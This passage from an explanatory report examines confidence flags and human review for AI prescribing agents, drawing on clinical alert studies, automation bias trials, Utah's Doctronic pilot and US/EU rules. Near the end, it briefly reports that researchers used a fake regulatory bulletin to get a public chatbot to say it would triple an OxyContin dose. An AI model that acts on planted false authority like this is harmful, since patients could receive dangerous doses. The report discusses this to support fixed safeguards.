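Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong dose that goes out unflagged and 0 otherwise, and the clinic wants such errors in at most 0.5 per cent of all renewals. With 999 past renewals, it can accept a cut-off that would have missed at most 4 errors, since (4 + 1) / 1,000 is 0.5 per cent. If the clinic considers a dose that is too low half as bad, it could count that error as half a unit. The limit still holds only on average, and only if new cases resemble old ones.

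The limit in this example applies to all renewals. A limit on the error rate among unflagged renewals is harder to guarantee, because that rate can go up or down as flagging becomes stricter. Learn then Test addresses this by running a statistical test on each candidate cut-off and keeping those that pass. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) uses it for groups of medical models that discuss a question until they agree. Its system, ProbeGuard, scores how the agreement came about. When the vote is unanimous, it also looks for evidence against the answer, to catch shared mistakes that a simple vote count misses.

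No method can make a poor model accurate enough without stopping some of its recommendations. If 20 per cent of an agent's recommendations are wrong and the clinic wants at most 10 per cent wrong among those that go through, even a perfect flag has to stop about 11 per cent of all recommendations, and a realistic one has to stop many more. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives a minimum of this kind for tasks such as extracting drug names from clinical notes, so a developer can check beforehand whether a target is achievable. It also reports that rule-of-thumb cut-offs exceeded their error targets in 7.5 to 12.5 per cent of settings.

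A flag can cover just part of a document. *CARE* (2026) applies conformal methods to medical summaries and flags individual sentences, which keeps drafts that an all-or-nothing rule would discard. In a preliminary study, reviewers who used it caught more omissions without spending more time. An agent recommending apixaban could similarly flag only the dose in a prescription.

### When the methods disagree

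Suppose an agent's error risks are calibrated and its 10,000 renewals fall into four groups (invented figures).

| Error risk | Renewals | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 | 80 |
| 8% | 500 | 40 |
| 4% | 1,100 | 44 |
| 0.45% | 8,000 | 36 |

The next table applies each method under the same assumptions as before: a review costs 1 unit, an error that gets through costs 50, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors they see.

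| Method | Flags | Errors left unflagged | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | 0 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Workload: staff can review 900 | 900 | 80 | 6,100 |
| Cost: flag risks above 2.5% | 2,000 | 36 | 5,440 |
| Guarantee: at most 20 unflagged errors | about 5,560 | 20 | about 8,360 |

If staff can review only 900 renewals, they never reach the group with a 4 per cent risk. Reviewing those 1,100 cases would cost 1,100 units and prevent 1,760 units of harm, which supports adding reviewers. Without them, lowering the cut-off to 2.5 per cent would only create a queue in which urgent cases could wait behind minor ones.

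The guarantee requires staff to check thousands of renewals that are almost all correct, which makes sense only if an error is much worse than the clinic assumed. A cut-off of 0.45 per cent corresponds to an H of about 278, so a clinic that insists on this target is treating a wrong dose as more than five times as harmful as its own figure of 50 implies. The clinic should either revise that figure or relax the target.

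HetMedAgent's moving threshold drifts towards the point where clinicians change half of the flagged recommendations, so it follows none of these methods. With the costs used here, that threshold would leave far too many errors unflagged. For apixaban, the cost rule is probably the best starting point, since anyone can inspect and dispute its assumptions. The clinic can then check whether staff can handle the resulting flags, and use past cases to test how many errors would still go unflagged.

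## How clinicians respond to flags and what flags change in care

A flag on the apixaban renewal helps the patient only if it leads a clinician to a better decision. The cost rule for setting a threshold assumed that reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors they see, but the real share depends on how they respond to flags. A clinician who gets dozens of flags a day may dismiss this one unread. Another may open it, see that the agent recommends 5 mg with 95 per cent confidence, and approve the dose without looking for a creatinine result. Either way, the patient gets the same prescription as without the flag.

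A doctor working with a model does not always do better than the model alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two randomised trials by Goh and colleagues. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. In the second, physicians who used GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care than those who did not, but they took longer and were not clearly better than GPT-4 alone.

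### Alerts that clinicians ignore

The classic example of excessive alerts is a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that the medical records company Epic supplied to US hospitals. Wong and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2021). It flagged 18 per cent of hospital stays, but only 12 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis, and it missed two thirds of the patients who did. Some correct flags were of little use because clinicians were already treating the patient. The model caught sepsis that clinicians had not treated promptly in just 7 per cent of all sepsis cases.

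Epic released a revised version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. In 2024, another Michigan study found that the original model did little better than guessing when researchers counted only scores from before clinicians ordered a blood culture. The model probably relied in part on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis. Neither study measured whether the alerts changed patients' outcomes.

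Clinicians can also ignore good alerts. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' work at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Patients there usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's supervised internship. When the officer finishes typing in a field such as diagnosis or medications, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, yellow as a bell that the officer can open or ignore, and red as a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

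Red means a high probability or severity of harm, but it has no numerical cut-off. The prompt defines each colour and gives examples, so Penda changes the threshold by rewriting the prompt. In early tests, missing details of the patient's history triggered so many red alerts that Penda relaxed the definition. Missing vital signs still count as red.

The first design had only red pop-ups, and Penda later added yellow ones for less serious problems. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about a raised heart rate prompted an officer to listen to the baby's heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

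From January to April 2025, Penda showed the alerts to 57 officers and recorded them without displaying them for another 49, covering about 40,000 visits in total. At the start of the study, about 45 per cent of visits got a red alert on the first check of at least one part of the record, and 35 to 40 per cent still had one at the end of the visit. The percentage with a red alert at the end was similar whether or not officers could see the alerts, so the alerts were changing very little.

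Penda reviewed the red alerts and found them generally sound, so false alarms were probably not the main reason visits ended in red. The software was often slow, and some officers wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Penda cut the average response time to under three seconds and coached officers to write notes during the visit. It also told each officer how many of their visits ended in red and how they ranked against colleagues. The share of visits ending in red then fell to 20 per cent, while it stayed at 40 per cent among officers who couldn't see the alerts. The share that started red also fell, from 45 to 35 per cent, which suggests officers had learned to avoid some mistakes.

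The ranking rewards officers for clearing every red alert, even when the alert is wrong. An officer might also clear an alert by editing the note without changing the treatment.

### What AI Consult changed for patients

Physicians who did not know which officers had seen alerts rated 5,666 randomly chosen visits. After the first month, officers with alerts made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57 to 49 per cent. In the first month, before the coaching began, the reduction in treatment errors was 4 per cent and could have been due to chance.

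The table shows how often the physicians found an error, by the colour of the tool's last check.

| Last check | History | Tests ordered | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3% | 29.4% | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 22.7% | 32.5% | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 14.5% | 30.7% | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The colours tracked errors in three of the four areas, but not in the choice of tests. A third of the treatment plans with a green tick still had an error. Some of these errors may be differences of opinion, because two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only slightly better than chance on whether the treatment was wrong (kappa 0.22).

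Eight days after the visit, 3.8 per cent of patients in the alert group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39 per cent of patients answered the follow-up call. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

A later randomised trial with different funding measured patients' health more thoroughly. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and analysed data from 9,347 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by an error such as a missed diagnosis.

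Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients with AI Consult and 2.0 per cent without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The trial therefore did not show a benefit, but Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could have missed a smaller improvement. Deaths and hospital admissions were rarer, at 14 with the tool and 17 without. Simulations suggested that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such events.

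The documented quality of care improved. A panel of family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they judged the treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8 per cent of the advice to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5 per cent of cases, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent. The panel considered 716 of the 1,000 responses unjustified. Only 232 responses ignored the advice entirely, so at least 484 of the unjustified ones followed some or all of it, and a count of dismissed alerts would miss them. An officer could, for example, add the missing temperature to the record but still prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic.

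Unlike in the earlier study, officers received no extra incentives to act on the alerts, which may have limited the effect. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) also reports a modest effect. Risks in the clinicians' original notes were fully resolved in 8.0 per cent of encounters, and clinicians followed harmful and helpful advice at different rates.

### Deferring to a wrong recommendation

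Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. Qazi and colleagues measured it in a randomised trial, first released as the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* and then published in *NEJM AI* in 2026. They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases along with ChatGPT's recommendations, which they could ignore. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. For one of the two groups, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

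That group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent in the group with error-free advice. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, accuracy on those was about 29 percentage points lower. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, and the inserted errors were clinically significant. The trial compared wrong advice with error-free advice and had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether physicians would have done better unaided.

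Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

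Both experiments contained far more errors than a clinic should see. If only one apixaban renewal in fifty is wrong, reviewers will see long runs of correct recommendations and may become less careful in checking them. Explanations don't necessarily help. In a trial by Jabbour and colleagues that *AI Consilium* cites, biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

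One safeguard is to change the order in which the clinician sees information. For the apixaban renewal, the screen could first show that the creatinine result is missing and prompt the clinician to enter it, then show the agent's suggested dose only after they have done so.

### What to show with a flag

A warning about the individual case can reduce automation bias. In a 2026 follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi and colleagues gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and traffic light for each case. The rating was averaged across three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning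 than physicians who did not see this information (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

That is direct evidence that a score for each case can help physicians, but it may overstate the benefit, because other models may spot an error that a researcher has inserted more easily than a mistake that all the models share. The group saw both the overall accuracy and the ratings for each case, so the trial can't show which helped.

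The overall accuracy figure probably contributed little. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) discusses a controlled study in which 272 participants saw an AI's performance described in one of five ways. Stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but showing how it had performed on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. Participants who made better decisions did not report understanding the system any better, so asking users whether a display is clear is a poor way to test whether it improves decisions. The article does not say whether any participants were clinicians, so the results may not apply to them.

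In the earlier example of 100 renewals with a confidence of 0.90, the agent was right for only four of the ten patients on ritonavir. "Right in 4 of 10 past renewals for patients on this drug" would warn a clinician much better than "90 per cent accurate". But ten cases are too few to give a precise rate, since 4 out of 10 is compatible with true accuracy from 12 to 74 per cent.

Clinicians want to see different information depending on why the agent is unsure. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians who prescribe drugs. It described two cases that an agent had escalated because of low confidence. In one, several drugs were defensible and the evidence did not clearly favour any of them. In the other, the agent's training data contained few similar patients. The first case corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty and the second to epistemic uncertainty,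 although the survey did not use those terms.

| Preferred display | Several defensible drugs | Unfamiliar kind of patient |
|---|---|---|
| Competing options with confidence values | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Patient's clinical data only | 15.3% | 46.9% |

Most of these clinicians would presumably want to see the arguments for continuing and for stopping apixaban in the patient who had a brain haemorrhage last year. Their preference is less clear when the patient is unfamiliar to the model, because more than a third still wanted to see options. LaRocco and colleagues argue against showing a recommendation in that situation, since the model has no validated basis for one and clinicians may defer to it anyway. The survey did not include a case with a missing fact, such as the absent creatinine.

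These are stated preferences, mostly from clinicians in one university hospital system. Nobody tested whether the preferred displays lead to better decisions, and Qazi and colleagues' first trial shows that physicians can defer to wrong advice even after training.

### Who sets the threshold and who is responsible

In the same survey, 67.4 per cent of clinicians would not permit AI agents to prescribe without calibrated escalation, the survey's term for a flag based on confidence. They would not necessarily permit it with escalation. When LaRocco and colleagues asked about agents prescribing without a clinician's sign-off, support was highest, at 23.5 per cent, for refills of low-risk drugs in patients without complex conditions. For refills of high-risk drugs, which would probably include apixaban, it was 5 per cent or less.

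The clinicians also rated an agent with uncalibrated escalation as less safe than one with no escalation. On a scale where 3 meant equally safe, the uncalibrated agent averaged 2.06, compared with 3.71 for the calibrated version. The survey did not ask for reasons, but an unreliable flag could make staff less careful with the cases it doesn't flag.

No single option for who should set the threshold won a majority. Only 5.3 per cent of respondents chose the AI company, while a combined 59.5 per cent chose a regulator, an independent clinical board or another body with several interests represented. Such a body can't know how many flags a particular clinic has time to review, so it could sensibly set the highest acceptable error rate for each kind of drug and let the clinic choose a threshold that meets it. The clinic would also need the authority to stop using the agent if its clinicians can't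 keep up with the flags.

LaRocco and colleagues also asked who would be responsible if a patient had a serious reaction to a drug an agent had prescribed. Respondents rated each party's responsibility from 0 to 5 in four scenarios. On average, they held the company, regulator and health system more responsible than the clinician and patient in every scenario. The gap was smallest when the agent had reported low confidence and the clinician had reviewed and approved the prescription. Respondents assigned the clinician slightly less responsibility when the agent had reported high confidence. They gave the patient the least responsibility throughout, even though the patient had consented to the use of AI.

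The researchers suggest dividing liability by the type of uncertainty. The clinician would more naturally be responsible for a choice between defensible options, and the developer for an error caused by gaps in the model's knowledge. This would be hard to apply because current methods often can't separate the two types. A developer would also have a financial reason to classify its model's errors as clinical ambiguity. A more practical basis for assigning liability is a log of what information the agent had, what it showed the clinician and how long the clinician had to respond. If the agent never showed that the creatinine result was missing, it would be unfair to blame the clinician for overlooking it.

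### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing AI prescription renewals with decreasing physician review. The state has allowed a startup, Doctronic, to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Physicians review the output for the first 250 patients. In the final phase, they will review only 5 to 10 per cent of renewals, according to The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026). In April, Bressman wrote in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) that similar pilots were due to follow.

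If physicians found no errors in 250 renewals, the rule of three would put the error rate below about 1.2 per cent. In the final phase, reviewing a random 5 per cent of renewals would help the state monitor the error rate but would catch only about one error in twenty. Patients whose renewals were not reviewed would depend on the agent to recognise its own difficult cases.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), which runs the pilot, states in a May memorandum that the system automatically escalates to a physician when it detects clinical uncertainty. The memorandum does not describe a confidence score, a threshold or a test of calibration, so it doesn't establish how the system detects uncertainty or whether confidence in individual cases plays any part.

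The safeguards that the office describes in detail are fixed rules. Apixaban is one of the drugs on the list, and the office proposed four steps for it:

1. Before each refill, the system asks about signs of bleeding, symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, new interacting drugs, and recent or planned procedures. Any positive answer sends the request to a physician.
2. The first refill covers 30 days.
3. A physician sees the patient at about 90 days, checks kidney function and reconsiders whether the drug is still needed. Physician reviews then follow twice a year.
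4. The system releases a refill only if current laboratory values are on file.

The fourth rule would stop the renewal for the 83-year-old who has no creatinine result, however confident the agent was. The first rule might miss the patient who has just started ritonavir, because it lists only aspirin and other anti-inflammatory painkillers as interacting drugs.

Apixaban is on the list, and its dose can depend on a laboratory result that a pharmacy's dispensing record does not reliably include. This weakens the office's case against requiring access to patients' full medical records. The office argues that such access would add little safety because the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. It recommended encouraging patients to share their records while letting them decline.

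Fixed rules also help against deliberate deception. The Next Web reports that security researchers gave Doctronic's public chatbot a fake regulatory bulletin, and the chatbot then said it would triple the standard dose of the opioid OxyContin. Doctronic and the state replied that the pilot uses a different, more secure system. The pilot also excludes controlled substances, so an OxyContin prescription should be impossible regardless of the model's confidence.

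The evidence on performance is limited. Doctronic told the state that its AI had matched clinicians' treatment plans in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent-care cases. The four disagreements are compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 0.2 to 2 per cent, and urgent care is a different task from renewing long-term drugs. The Stanford summary of a March article reports no plans for independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's own findings. In May, the office stated that findings would be public, but its memorandum gave no results on errors, escalations or patients' health.

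Responsibility was also unsettled. Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot.

### What US and EU rules require

US rules do not require a calibrated confidence score for each recommendation. LaRocco and colleagues point out that the FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices relies on overall accuracy, results for patient subgroups and summary documents about the model. A product could meet these expectations with good average results and still give no warning about the apixaban patient.

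It is also unclear which rules apply to an agent that prescribes. Bressman argues that Utah's system meets the FDA's definition of a medical device, while Utah and Doctronic treat prescribing as the practice of medicine, which states regulate. As of April 2026, the FDA had not commented publicly on the pilot. A bill in Congress, H.R. 238, would allow AI to qualify as a prescriber, but it had not left committee by then.

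The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, once they apply, will require developers to state a system's accuracy and known limitations. Developers will also have to design the system so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output, override it and stay aware of automation bias. The Act does not prescribe a confidence score for each case or a threshold for human review, so a hospital that wants either will have to put it in the contract with its supplier.
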